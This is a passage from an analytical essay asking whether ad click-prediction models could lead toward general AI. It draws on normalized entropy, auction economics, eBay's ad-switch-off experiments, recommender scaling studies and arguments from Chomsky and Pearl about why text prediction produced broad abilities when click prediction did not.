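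*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) defines irreducible error relative to the features available, so a company that learned about Saturday's purchase could reduce it. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) adds that nobody can measure the ultimate limit to prediction. In *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (2022), Ardalani, Wu and colleagues found that the loss of Meta's click models fell along a curve towards a constant, which they interpreted as irreducible error. But a curve fitted to one family of models can't show how much of that constant a different kind of model could remove.

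The case for sufficiency has a gap, because a company can measure its total loss but can't tell how much of it is irreducible and how much is the predictor's own error. Even a perfect understanding of people could reduce only the error, so it might improve predictions a lot or very little, depending on how large that error is.

It can at least compare that total with a simple baseline. The raw loss is a poor guide, because even perfect predictions have a much higher loss when the click rate is near 50% than when it is near 2%. Meta therefore uses normalized entropy, which is the loss divided by the loss of always predicting the average click rate. At an average rate of 2%, the baseline is

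−0.02 ln 0.02 − 0.98 ln 0.98 ≈ 0.098 nats

A model with a loss of 0.0784 has a normalized entropy of 0.0784 / 0.098, or 0.80, which means its loss is a fifth lower than the baseline's.

Real figures can be close to this. *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (Mosaffa and Rafieian, 2026) analysed 2015 data from a mobile advertising platform in a large Asian country, where people clicked on 1.76% of the ads in the test sample. A model that used only context, such as the type of app and the time of day, and no information about the individual reached a normalized entropy of about 0.81.

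Companies pursue much smaller improvements. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (Landy, Tiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that the company conventionally treats a 0.05% improvement in a model's normalized entropy as material. That would take the model above from 0.8000 to 0.7996. The loss is insensitive to moderate errors, as the 3.6% prediction showed, so at a 2% click rate a company would gain only about 0.05% by correcting a 6% error in every prediction, such as 1.88% where the truth is 2%.

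### What a wrong prediction costs

Whether a 6% error matters depends on what the company does with the prediction. Suppose two ads compete for one space. The first advertiser bids $2 a click and 3% of viewers would click, so a thousand views bring 30 clicks worth $60. The second bids $5 but only 1% would click, so a thousand views are worth $50. The first ad should win. Now suppose the model underestimates its click rate:

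| Estimated click rate of first ad | Estimated value per thousand views | Winner | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (correct) | $60 | First ad | $0 |
| 2.7% (10% too low) | $54 | First ad | $0 |
| 2.4% (20% too low) | $48 | Second ad | $10 |

The 10% error doesn't change which ad wins, but the 20% error makes the system pick the wrong one, which loses $10 per thousand views, or one cent a view. A larger underestimate would lose no more, because the second ad is still worth $50. If the two ads had been closer in value, a smaller error would have swapped them, but the swap would have cost less. Overestimating a very poor ad can cost more, up to nearly $60, but people won't click on it, and each view without a click lowers the estimate.

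A prediction error too small to change which ad wins can still change what the advertiser pays. The table values each click at the advertiser's bid, but Bing, for example, uses a second-price rule, under which the winner pays roughly the lowest bid that would still have won. With the correct estimate of 30 clicks, that is $50 divided by 30, or $1.67 a click. If the model predicts only 27 clicks, an error of 10%, the price rises to $1.85. The same ad wins and gets the same 30 clicks, but its advertiser pays about 11% more for them.

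The average loss also doesn't reliably indicate how much better the choices have become. When Mosaffa and Rafieian added location data to their context model, the loss fell only from 0.073 to 0.072. Yet they estimated that always showing the ad with the highest predicted click rate would have raised clicks over the platform's existing method by 20.4% without location data and by 28.7% with it. A tiny average improvement can matter a good deal if it comes in the cases where it changes which ad is shown.

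Marcus is right to contrast advertising, where 80% accuracy might be enough, with medicine and driving, but accuracy is the wrong measure for click prediction. At a 2% click rate, a program that always predicts "no click" is right 98% of the time but useless for ranking ads. The fields differ mainly in how serious mistakes are and how soon people discover them.

An advertising company can make do with statistical approximation because it usually learns within minutes whether somebody clicked, and its worst mistake on any one view costs it a few cents. The ad auction only has to distinguish a 3% chance of a click from a 1% chance, and a busy site can collect thousands of relevant examples in a day. A self-driving car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb needs much finer estimates. If hitting someone is a million times worse than braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance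 of a collision exceeds one in a million. Its software therefore has to distinguish a chance of one in a hundred thousand from one in ten million, in situations that hardly ever appear in its data. Feedback can also be slow in medicine, where a doctor who misses a tumour may not find out for a year, when it may be too late to correct the mistake.

### Small errors, billions of views

An error that nobody looking at a single page would notice can still cost a lot of money. If a company shows a billion ads a day and a flaw causes its model to pick the wrong ad 1% of the time, losing one cent each time, the company loses $100,000 a day, or more than $36 million a year.

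The companies' own estimates are larger. Ling and colleagues estimated that a 0.1% improvement in accuracy would earn Bing hundreds of millions of dollars more. At Meta, Landy and colleagues used an automated method to decide how to enlarge 34 advertising models. Normalized entropy improved by an average of 0.66%, and the company's main business measures rose by a total of 0.36% in live tests. They estimated that these gains were worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

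The phrase "good enough" is slightly misleading. Although the 2013 system was good enough to make a fortune, improving it was still worth a lot of money. The sufficiency claim is convincing if it means a company can become rich without general cognition, but much less so if it means the company would gain nothing from a system that understood more.

A recent change at Meta illustrates how useful a little understanding can be. Many advertisers care less about clicks than about conversions, which are purchases or other actions they want people to take. To predict conversions, the usual method multiplies the predicted click rate by the predicted share of clicks that lead to a conversion. But Meta's standard model treated all clicks alike. *MARCO* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who tap an ad's main button convert nearly four times as often as people who click to like it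 or comment on it.

The model had therefore been underestimating the button taps and overestimating the likes. The two errors cancelled out in its average, which looked almost perfect, but in the auction they meant that ads that attracted likes could beat ads that sold things. When Meta predicted the two kinds of click separately, more than 99% of this error disappeared. Normalized entropy improved by only 0.223%, but conversions per click rose by 2.8%.

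Once someone realised that liking an advertisement and trying to buy the product are different acts, the software could go back to counting and didn't need to understand shopping. Shen and colleagues also show that a larger model wouldn't have solved the problem on its own, because no single number can be right for both kinds of click. As in 2013, understanding was valuable and people supplied it. Whether the models could come to supply it themselves is a harder question that can't be answered from these older designs.

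### A likely click and a useful advertisement

Even a perfect click predictor would leave out something that advertisers badly want to know. It estimates how likely a person is to click if the company shows the ad. The advertiser wants to know how much the ad changes what people buy:

effect of the ad = P(purchase if shown) − P(purchase if not shown)

A correct prediction that someone will click on an ad does not necessarily mean that the ad will change what they do. Someone who searches for "ebay shoes" is very likely to click on an ad for eBay, and a good model will predict this correctly, but that person was probably going to eBay anyway.

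In 2012, eBay tested this by switching off its ads for searches containing its own name on Yahoo! and Microsoft's search engine. Blake and colleagues, who all worked at eBay's research labs during the study, reported that 99.5% of the lost clicks moved to the free links in the ordinary search results, so eBay had been paying for visitors it would have had anyway.

eBay then tried the same thing with ordinary product searches such as "cell phone". It stopped bidding for 60 days in areas that accounted for a random 30% of its American traffic. Sales hardly changed. New and infrequent customers did buy more when they saw the ads, but most of the money went on reaching regular customers, who bought just as much without them. A conventional statistical analysis had put the return on this advertising at over 4,100%, or over 1,400% after adjusting for time and place. The experiment put it at −63%,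 with a margin of error that ran from −124% to −3%.

eBay was unusually well known, so a small shop might get much more from its ads. But the problem hasn't gone away. TikTok buys advertising to attract new users, and Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, found that the number of users credited to its ads consistently exceeded the number that experiments showed the ads had brought in.

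Advertising does in one sense need an understanding of cause and effect, because a record of clicks can't show what people would have done without the ad. But a company can measure an ad's effect by experiment, without any theory of why people buy things. It picks some people at random, withholds the ad from them and compares what the two groups buy. Such experiments are expensive, and *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that advertisers won't run them for every campaign or audience.

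TikTok used a generalized linear model, from the same family as logistic regression, to extrapolate from campaigns that had an experiment to those that didn't, even though this looks like a task for deeper understanding. The model learned from past experiments how much to correct each day's figures, using inputs such as holidays and signs of how fast the user base was growing by itself. After TikTok adjusted its spending in line with the corrected figures, the share of credited users whom the ads hadn't brought in fell by about 15 percentage points.

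Google had less reason than eBay to care whether the ads produced extra sales, because it charged eBay for every click. It could therefore earn a great deal by predicting clicks well, even where the ads did nothing for the advertisers.

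## Do larger advertising models come to need knowledge of the world?

The click predictors of 2013 and 2014 relied on people for most of the understanding, but that may only have been an early stage. Once every company has found the easy patterns in its click records, further improvement might require knowledge of what an advertisement is selling and why somebody would want it. Competition would then push click predictors towards general intelligence even if nobody intended it, and the claim that they are a dead end would be wrong.

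### What an identifier leaves out

A typical click model of about 2020 consisted mostly of lookup tables. The company gave every user, product and ad an identifier, such as ad 48213, and the tables held a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Training adjusted the rows so that ads clicked by similar people ended up with similar numbers, and a fairly small neural network turned the rows into a prediction of whether a user would click. Ardalani and colleagues report that these tables held more than 90% of a model's parameters, or weights.

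This works well for an ad with a long record. But suppose the shoe shop starts selling kayaks, and its first kayak ad becomes number 48214. Nobody has clicked on it, so its row contains arbitrary numbers, and being next to 48213 means nothing. The model may have data on how the shop's other ads have done, but the identifier contains no information about this ad being for a kayak.

Making such a model bigger didn't help much. Facebook's recommendation models grew twentyfold in parameters between 2019 and 2021, yet Ardalani and colleagues found in 2022 that adding parameters had almost stopped improving click prediction. They fitted a scaling law, a regular relationship between a model's loss and the resources that go into it:

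loss = αx^(−β) + γ

Here x is the amount of data, parameters or computing, and γ is the loss floor, taken to be irreducible error. For data, β was about 0.1, so ten times as much data would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor. Parameter scaling was "out of steam", whereas language models were still improving strongly as they grew.

Bigger click models seemed to do little except memorise more identifiers, and that evidence alone would make the dead-end claim look very strong. But Ardalani and colleagues limited their conclusion to the design they studied, and companies have since changed that design.

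### Histories and descriptions

Older click models mostly received summaries of a person's past behaviour. Many newer ones use a transformer, which takes in the events themselves, in order. For example, somebody might look at running socks on Monday, click on a shoe ad on Tuesday and buy the shoes on Thursday. The transformer turns each event into a list of numbers and calculates how much weight each event should have in interpreting the others. It could learn that someone who has just bought shoes is less likely to click on another shoe ad. If the events are recorded only as identifiers, though, the model receives a history such as "48213, then 9077, then 48213 again", with no description of the products.

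Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, tested how much it helps to add descriptions. They trained transformers of different depths on 30 billion examples from Meta's production systems. Some versions received identifiers only. Others also received content embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise text and images so that similar things get similar numbers. The table gives the change in normalized entropy (lower is better) compared with a one-layer model that had the descriptions:

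| Inputs | One layer | Four layers | Gain from extra layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers only | +0.06% | −0.01% | 0.07 points |
| Identifiers and content | 0.00% | −0.118% | 0.118 points |

Extra layers helped the model both with and without these semantic features, but they helped about 1.7 times as much with them. Even the 0.07-point gain is real, since a change of 0.02% is already statistically significant on Meta's data. Xiong and colleagues' conclusion that the features are "a prerequisite for scaling" is therefore stronger than their numbers support.

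Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for films in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*. Adding each film's genre to the input of a recommender built on a language model made its suggestions worse with a small training set and better with the full one. So there is some evidence that larger systems can use knowledge that smaller ones can't.

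The knowledge in LLaTTE, however, came from other models rather than from predicting clicks. Meta produced the content embeddings with fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, its language model, along with other models that process text and images. If the click model treats kayaks and paddles as related before anyone has clicked on either, it does so because another model learned from text or images that they belong together.

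The ranking model itself may not need much knowledge of the items it ranks, although some model must have that knowledge for the items to be compared. *EST* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using the descriptions at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one. Feeding the descriptions in directly raised AUC by 0.44%, and turning them into category-like codes raised it by 0.47%. The best method raised it by 1.18% and used the descriptions only to calculate how similar each candidate was to items the person had interacted with before. Adding the descriptions themselves to this method reduced the gain to 0.95%.

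### What companies get from larger models

With the new designs, making models larger improves their predictions again. In LLaTTE, each tenfold increase in computing produced roughly the same further improvement. The extra computing helped most when it was used to process longer histories, which give the model more information about the person rather than about the world.

The clearest commercial result comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's ad system. Most ad systems score a list of candidates, but Kuaishou's generates a short code for the ad it selects, one piece at a time, much as a language model generates words. The codes come from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL, a general model that handles pictures and text, so ads with similar content get similar codes. A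 new ad has a usable code within seconds of its arrival.

Xue and colleagues ran live tests with four sizes of model. Compared with Kuaishou's older system, the smallest model (0.03 billion parameters) raised advertising revenue by 2.13%, and the largest (0.32 billion) raised it by 4.43%. That gain is large for an advertising company, but it doesn't necessarily come from a better understanding of the world. Better codes added only 0.24 percentage points of revenue over an earlier generative system, which already used codes of this type. Changes to the training, such as giving more weight to valuable users and to purchases, added about 2.1 points.

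Kuaishou replaced the meaning in the last part of each code with details such as the advertiser's account number. Two ads with identical content can perform very differently if one advertiser wants purchases and the other wants sign-ups, and the video doesn't show which goal each advertiser has.

Some of the other recent gains come from better engineering. Click models combine thousands of different inputs in small, irregular calculations, which leave chips idle much of the time while data is fetched. *Kunlun* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026) reorganised these calculations at Meta and raised the share of the chips' theoretical capacity in use from 17% to 37%, compared with 40–60% for language models. Meta's main business metrics improved by 1.2%. Kunlun's lead over an older Meta design also grew with more computing, from 0.31% in normalized entropy at the smallest scale to 0.79% at the largest, but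 the inputs differed between scales, which may explain part of the increase.

In *On the Practice of Scaling Search Conversion Rate Prediction*, Pak, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no improvement at the Korean retailer Coupang from increasing a transformer's depth from one layer to eight. Giving the transformer more and wider inputs did help. The company still raised its search conversion rate by 2.6% with two and a half times the data and eight times the computing per prediction.

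A larger advertising model does not necessarily do more kinds of work. *Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of Meta's ranking models. The larger, which the paper calls a foundation model, uses about 35 times as much computing per prediction as the smaller and was trained on 122 billion examples. Both predict clicks and conversions, but the larger does so for more parts of Meta's apps. Language models are called foundation models because people can adapt them to thousands of jobs, whereas Meta's larger model makes the same two kinds of prediction as the smaller one.

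### A few milliseconds

The main obstacle to letting a large language model choose the ads is time. According to *AdNanny* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model with billions of parameters typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to respond. Microsoft's Bing has between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds to find the candidate ads, rank them and run the auction. A chatbot user will wait several seconds for one good answer, but an ad system may have to score thousands of candidates before the page loads. Scoring 1,000 ads one after another in 20 milliseconds would leave 0.02 milliseconds for each. Companies score many ads in parallel, but this takes more chips, and the revenue from each page view has to cover the cost.

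Live advertising models are therefore much smaller than general AI models. *RankUp* (2026) describes enlarging the models behind ads on Weixin, the Chinese messaging app, from about 10 million parameters to 100 million. Kuaishou deployed its 160-million-parameter version, although the version twice that size had earned more in tests. DeepSeek-R1, an open language model, has 671 billion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many as Kuaishou's deployed model. *Scaling Transformers for Discriminative Recommendation via Generative Pretraining* (2025) presents a method for enlarging ranking models but reports that efficiency problems had kept a very large one from going online.

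Companies get around the limit mostly by doing the slow work in advance. Meta runs a large LLaTTE model whenever a person does something informative, usually buying something. The model compresses the person's long history into 2,048 numbers and stores them. When the person next opens Facebook, a much smaller model combines the stored numbers with recent events. The large model uses more than 45 times as much computing on the history as the small one, and about half of any improvement in it carries over to the live predictions. The system reduced normalized entropy by 0.25% and raised conversions on Facebook's Feed and Reels by 4.3%, with no measurable delay. Those figures reflect the descriptions, the longer histories and the extra computing together, so we can't tell from them how much the descriptions alone contributed.

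Language models are used in the same way. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Reasoning-Augmented Recommendations* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes out its reasoning about a person's interests, and a fast ranking model later uses the stored text as an additional input. Baidu has tried to speed up the language model itself. *Efficient LLM-based Advertising via Model Compression and Parallel Verification* (2026) reports a speed gain of over 78% from storing the model's numbers less precisely and producing several steps of output at once.

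Microsoft's AdNanny works in the background, so it doesn't have to meet the deadline for serving an ad. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to do jobs such as writing likely searches for a new ad and judging whether existing ads suit the searches they appear beside. One of their examples pairs a search for a cheap hotel in downtown Paris with an ad for a luxury hotel there. The location is good but the match is only fair, because a five-star hotel is unlikely to be cheap. Judging this takes some knowledge of the world. Smaller models can then learn from AdNanny's judgments, and Microsoft has retired a collection of specialised models that used to do such jobs separately.

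### When a language model adds little

The best test of what general knowledge is worth to a recommender comes from YouTube. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, adapted Gemini to suggest the next video. They compared models that started from Gemini's trained weights with models that started from random ones. Some of each then went through a long extra stage of training on YouTube data before learning the final task. The table shows how often the right video was among a model's top ten suggestions:

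| Starting weights | Without the extra YouTube stage | With the extra YouTube stage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19% | 27% |
| Gemini | 23% | 28% |

The model that started from Gemini's weights did four percentage points better than the one that started from random weights when both skipped the extra stage of training on YouTube data, and one point better when both went through it. This comparison somewhat understates the value of language, because half the examples in the YouTube stage were titles, descriptions, captions and similar text about videos, so the model with random weights also learned from a lot of text. Still, it recommended videos nearly as well without Gemini's broader training on text.

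*MiniOneRec* (2025) reports a clear advantage for pretrained weights on two public data sets, which contain far less data about behaviour than YouTube's records. The pretrained weights probably help because general knowledge substitutes for data about what people do. For example, knowing what a video is about helps when nobody has watched it yet, because the company has no record of who likes it.

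Several other results fit this. In *From Sessions to Serving* (2026), signals from a language model put the right item in the top ten 9.6 percentage points more often for product recommendations, where the catalogue was broad and most items had little data. The paper doesn't claim the same benefit everywhere. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) describes a language model that suggests advertisers for each user, which was particularly useful for people the company knew little about. Kuaishou's new system increased ad delivery for small and medium-sized advertisers by 17.5%, which Xue and colleagues attribute partly to its content-based codes.

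*ELEC* (2025) found that language models on their own generally predicted clicks less well than conventional models, probably because they don't capture the patterns in who clicks on what. Combining the two kinds of model worked better than using either alone.

This weakens the argument from competition. A company with more click data needs less general knowledge, at least for familiar items, and the companies with the most click data also have the most money to spend on models. Meta is a partial exception, since descriptions helped its deeper models despite its enormous click records. This may be because advertisers keep replacing their ads, so Meta always has many that hardly anyone has seen.

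### Which way does the ability flow?

If advertising were a route to general intelligence, a model that learned to predict clicks should also get better at other tasks. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a click model trained from scratch. Such a test would be hard to design because LLaTTE produces probabilities of clicks and purchases and cannot answer questions about chemistry, for example. Researchers could check whether its 2,048-number summary of a person helps predict other things that person does, but success would only show that the model can predict a broader range of online behaviour.

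The closest available evidence comes from language models that developers retrained to make recommendations, which mostly did worse on general questions afterwards. In *ReRec* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy correct examples, reduced reasoning scores by 15.7% and knowledge scores by 80%. *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation* (2026) also found a loss of general ability. Mixing general reasoning problems into the training reduced the loss and improved the recommendations, so general ability was helping with recommendation.

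Training a language model to make recommendations doesn't inevitably damage its general abilities. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model, built from the language model Qwen3-8B, that kept Qwen3-8B's general abilities on four standard tests, though models trained by an older method lost much of theirs. This result doesn't show that recommendation training adds general abilities.

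ReRec reports a contrary result. With reinforcement learning in place of ordinary fine-tuning, the model's reasoning score rose to 21.6% above where it had started. The experiment had no comparison model that received the same kind of training on another subject. Working out what people want may therefore be good practice for reasoning, or the kind of training may have mattered more than the subject. ReRec also handles requests in ordinary language and began as a language model, so it is a poor guide to what a click predictor would learn from billions of identifiers.

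Advertising companies benefit from general ability and knowledge of the world, but so far their advertising models have got both mainly from language models. Ten or even thirty-five times as much computing has made click predictors better at advertising, with no sign that they are becoming good at other things, which supports the claim that they are a dead end. But Meta, Microsoft and Kuaishou all now have a commercial reason to want better general models, so the industry doesn't appear content with narrow statistics.

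## Why did predicting text lead to broad abilities when predicting clicks did not?

The language models that supply advertising systems with knowledge of the world are also prediction systems. Developers first train them with cross-entropy loss, as they do click predictors, and some of the early engineering went into a commercial product, Google's translation service. People who call fitting functions to past data a dead end for general intelligence therefore have to explain how systems that began this way came to write software and prove theorems. But click predictors, with the same loss function and billions of new examples a day, have mostly just become better at predicting clicks, and people who reject the dead-end claim have to explain why.

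### From translation tables to GPT

A translation program of the 2000s would propose several English versions of a French sentence and use a language model to pick the one that read most like English. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes training Google's language model on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks). The result was a list of up to 300 billion n-grams, or short runs of words, with a count for each.

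Suppose the phrase "a cup of strong" occurs 1,000 times in the data, and the next word is "tea" in 120 of them. The model then gives "tea" a score of 0.12. If the data never contain "a flask of strong", the model drops the first word and looks up "flask of strong", then "of strong", and cuts the score by a fixed factor each time. The researchers named this rule Stupid Backoff. They applied for a patent on the system (Brants, Dean and colleagues, 2008), so this was product engineering as well as research. The list of counts is like a click table with many more rows, and it has the same weakness, because it doesn't connect "flask" with "cup".

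*Distributed Language Models* (Brants and Xu, 2009) nevertheless reports that translations improved by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the data, even at 2 trillion tokens. This pattern roughly resembled the scaling laws that later led companies to build very large neural networks.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, who all worked at Google, drew on that experience to advise researchers to stop looking for elegant theories of language and "follow the data". They wrote that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat elaborate models with less. They also recommended learning from raw text, because expert labelling is slow and expensive. One project to encode a chemistry textbook as formal knowledge had cost $10,000 a page. A critic, in a blog post republished by SmartData Collective, objected that they had set data against structure,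 when Google itself depended on links, a structure that people had imposed on the web.

The article's advice about raw text has held up extremely well, but its case against abstract representations hasn't. Halevy and colleagues distrusted representations with no counterpart in ordinary words because they thought these were hard to learn and check, and tended to lose information. The next steps all depended on such representations.

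Google researchers released word2vec in 2013. It trained a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours, then kept the list of numbers, or embedding, it learned for each word. "Cup" and "flask" appear among similar words, so they end up with similar numbers, and a system that learns something about cups also learns a little about flasks. Embeddings in click models work the same way, with shared clicks in place of shared neighbours.

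The original 2017 transformer was a translation system with two halves. One processed the source sentence, and the other generated the translation piece by piece, predicting each piece from the source sentence and the translation so far. Because a transformer can use all the preceding text, a word fifty places back could affect the prediction as much as the last one, which was impossible with a table of short phrases.

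OpenAI's GPT models, which began in 2018, kept only the half of the transformer that writes text. With no source sentence to translate, they predict the next token of any text. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a largely sceptical paper, notes that the 2020 version, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and could do few-shot learning. Text prediction stopped being narrow at about this point, because a user could type a few examples of a task, such as English words followed by their French equivalents, and the model would continue the pattern with no change to its weights.

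OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Google had counted in 2007, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between a phrase table and GPT-3. The phrase table could only reuse what it had stored, whereas GPT-3 had to compress its data into far fewer numbers, which favours patterns that apply in many places.

Translation research provided evidence that text prediction keeps improving with scale, and later a network design that could exploit this. But the path to GPT-3 was not a simple line of descent. Google's phrase tables contributed no code or weights to it, and neural language models began separately in a university, where Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal published one in 2003. Each step from the phrase tables to GPT also kept the prediction task while removing a restriction on it. Word2vec removed the need for phrases to match exactly,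 the transformer removed the short window, and GPT removed the restriction to translation.

### What is there to learn from a click?

Halevy and colleagues attributed the success of translation and speech recognition to the supply of examples. These tasks are much harder than sorting documents into categories, which extracts "just a few bits of information from each document", but people translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons, so a huge number of worked examples already exists. Something else must matter too, because people also provide billions of answers a day for click prediction without being asked, and it should have done at least as well if supply were enough.

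A more promising explanation is based on which kinds of knowledge would lower the loss. Suppose a model has to predict what follows "417 + 385 =". The sum of two three-digit numbers can be anything from 200 to 1,998, so a model that recognised only the format might spread its prediction evenly over 1,799 possible answers. A model that could add would put nearly all its probability on 802. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, has used the example of a detective story. Near the end, the detective gathers eight suspects and says, "The murderer is". The next word is a name, and a model that had kept track of the alibis could predict it much better than one that hadn't.

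Compare these with an ad for running shoes. On average 2% of people click on it, but among runners it is 4%:

| Prediction | Without the relevant knowledge | Loss (nats) | With it | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | Equal chance for 1,799 answers | 7.5 | 99% on the right answer | 0.01 |
| The murderer | Equal chance for eight suspects | 2.08 | 95% on the right name | 0.05 |
| A runner's click | 2% chance of a click | 0.176 | 4% chance of a click | 0.168 |

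A model that knows how to add can remove almost all of its loss in predicting the answer to a sum. But when it predicts whether a viewer will click, knowing that the viewer is a runner removes less than a twentieth of the expected loss, because most of that loss is irreducible.

A large network might memorise the sums for many of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. But there are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, so for longer sums a procedure for adding is both smaller and more accurate than a list. Training on text doesn't guarantee that a network will find the procedure, but it rewards the network for getting closer to one, which training on clicks can't do.

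In the detective story, a model could lower its loss without following the alibis, by noticing that this author usually makes the murderer the character nobody suspects. Following the alibis would also lower the loss very little. The murderer's name is one word in an 80,000-word novel, so the 2 nats saved on it average about 0.000025 nats a word over the whole book. Learning spelling, grammar and common phrases lowers the loss much more, and models tend to learn them first. This may be why abilities that look like reasoning appeared only in very large models trained on a great deal of text.

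A second advantage of text is that it contains examples of many tasks. The web has questions with answers below them, bug reports followed by corrected code, recipes converted to metric, and the same news in two languages. A model that predicts this text gets practice at all of these tasks and can give its answers as text. A click predictor outputs only probabilities, so it can't answer a question such as why people take up running.

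How much a model can learn from predicting an outcome depends on how much of that outcome follows from things it could work out from its input. A shopper's history records what they bought on Thursday, but a product review may add that the shoes were for a marathon and that the buyer's toes went numb at mile 20. People often explain the contrast between text and clicks by how much information each outcome carries. A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit, and a click at a 2% rate carries about 0.14 bits on average, whereas a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6. This difference is real but can't be the main explanation, because Kuaishou's newer system predicts a code for a whole ad, and a choice among a million ads can carry about 20 bits. A string of random letters also carries plenty of information, but a model can learn nothing from it.

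This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it cleanly. Language models are also thousands of times larger than live click models and have used far more computing, so size may explain some of the difference. In a 2022 study by Ardalani and colleagues, extra parameters had almost stopped improving click models but still improved language models. This is the best evidence that size isn't the only cause, because it is what one would expect if there were less to learn from clicks.

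### What reinforcement learning added

Today's systems first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. People may rate the answers, or a program may check them, for example by running the code or comparing a sum with the known result. Checking by program has become more important for hard problems.

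The second stage depends heavily on the first. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. If it makes 64 attempts, there is a 47% chance that at least one succeeds and gives training something to reinforce. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, the chance falls to about one in 16,000, and training almost always has nothing to reinforce. A network that starts from random weights and writes random letters would succeed far less often than that.

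Companies rarely publish a clean comparison of how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did in its 2025 paper on R1. It applied reinforcement learning with automatic checking to a pretrained model, without first showing the model worked solutions. The model's score on a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71%. The pretrained model could already solve some of these problems, and reinforcement learning made it far more reliable, mostly through long written reasoning in which the model checks and revises its work.

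The gains depend on being able to check the answers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) observed that recent improvements were limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where the right answers are clear. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. It tested 18 of them on questions that are easy for people, and varied how much they reasoned before answering. Raising the reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about pictures. Both settings use the same trained model, so this doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning, but it suggests that written reasoning helps most where each step can be put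 into words and checked.

Research on translation and text prediction produced the pretrained model, but the second stage, reinforcement learning, owes more to research on games and control, including DeepMind's, which Marcus suspected in 2019 was a dead end. "Statistical approximation" describes only part of how people build these systems, because reinforcement learning does not fit a model to a record of past answers.

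Advertising companies can use reinforcement learning too, with a click or a purchase as the reward. But an ad system can only choose an ad, so it can't happen to produce a useful line of argument that training could reinforce.

### The objections to statistical learning

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued for decades that predicting language isn't the same as explaining it. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull gave the example of a falling apple. "The apple will fall" is a prediction that may be correct, but an explanation would add that any such object would fall, because of gravity. They said that good explanations also rule things out, whereas for language models, languages that no human child could acquire are as easy to learn as real ones. They concluded that the models' success reveals nothing about what makes human language what it is.

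In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about impossible languages by training small GPT-2 models on English and on scrambled versions of it, including some with counting rules that no known language has. The models learned real English more easily. This doesn't show that language models acquire language as children do, and children need far less text. Chomsky's wider complaint, like Hofstadter's, is about explaining the mind rather than building useful machines. It shows that statistical learning can't produce general abilities only if we also assume that a system without the right explanation will fail somewhere. Such a system may well fail, but that has to be tested case by case.

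Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, makes a more precise objection. He distinguishes three kinds of question. The first is about what tends to go with what, such as whether people who see an ad buy more. The second is about what would happen if somebody intervened, such as by switching the ad off. The third is about what would have happened if a particular customer who saw the ad had not seen it. Pearl showed that data about the first kind can't in general settle the other two without assumptions about what causes what. In 2018 he described the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting.

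The objection that prediction teaches correlations rather than causes is very strong against click predictors, as eBay's experiment with switching off its ads illustrates. It is weaker against models trained on text, because people write down the results of their interventions. Medical journals report trials and engineers report what happened when they replaced a valve, so a model can learn conclusions about causes without running an experiment. Pearl made a similar point about language models in a 2023 interview. But to reach new causal conclusions rather than repeat someone else's, a system needs to act and observe what happens, or have good assumptions to reason from. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on the future of the field, says that passive learners typically get correlational models, while agents with bodies can test and revise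 causal ones. It adds that a body is sufficient for this but not strictly necessary. A language model can also intervene, in a limited setting, by writing a program, running it and reading the error message.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes much further and argues that AGI is impossible, because building it would require modelling a kind of system that mathematics can't adequately model. One reply it considers is the universal approximation theorem, which is roughly that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as you like. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that the data contain enough information. It also applies to click predictors as much as to language models, so it can't explain why only language models became broad. A separate problem with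 the impossibility argument is that engineers don't obviously need a model of the human mind to build a machine that does what minds do, just as they didn't need a model of a bird to build an aircraft.

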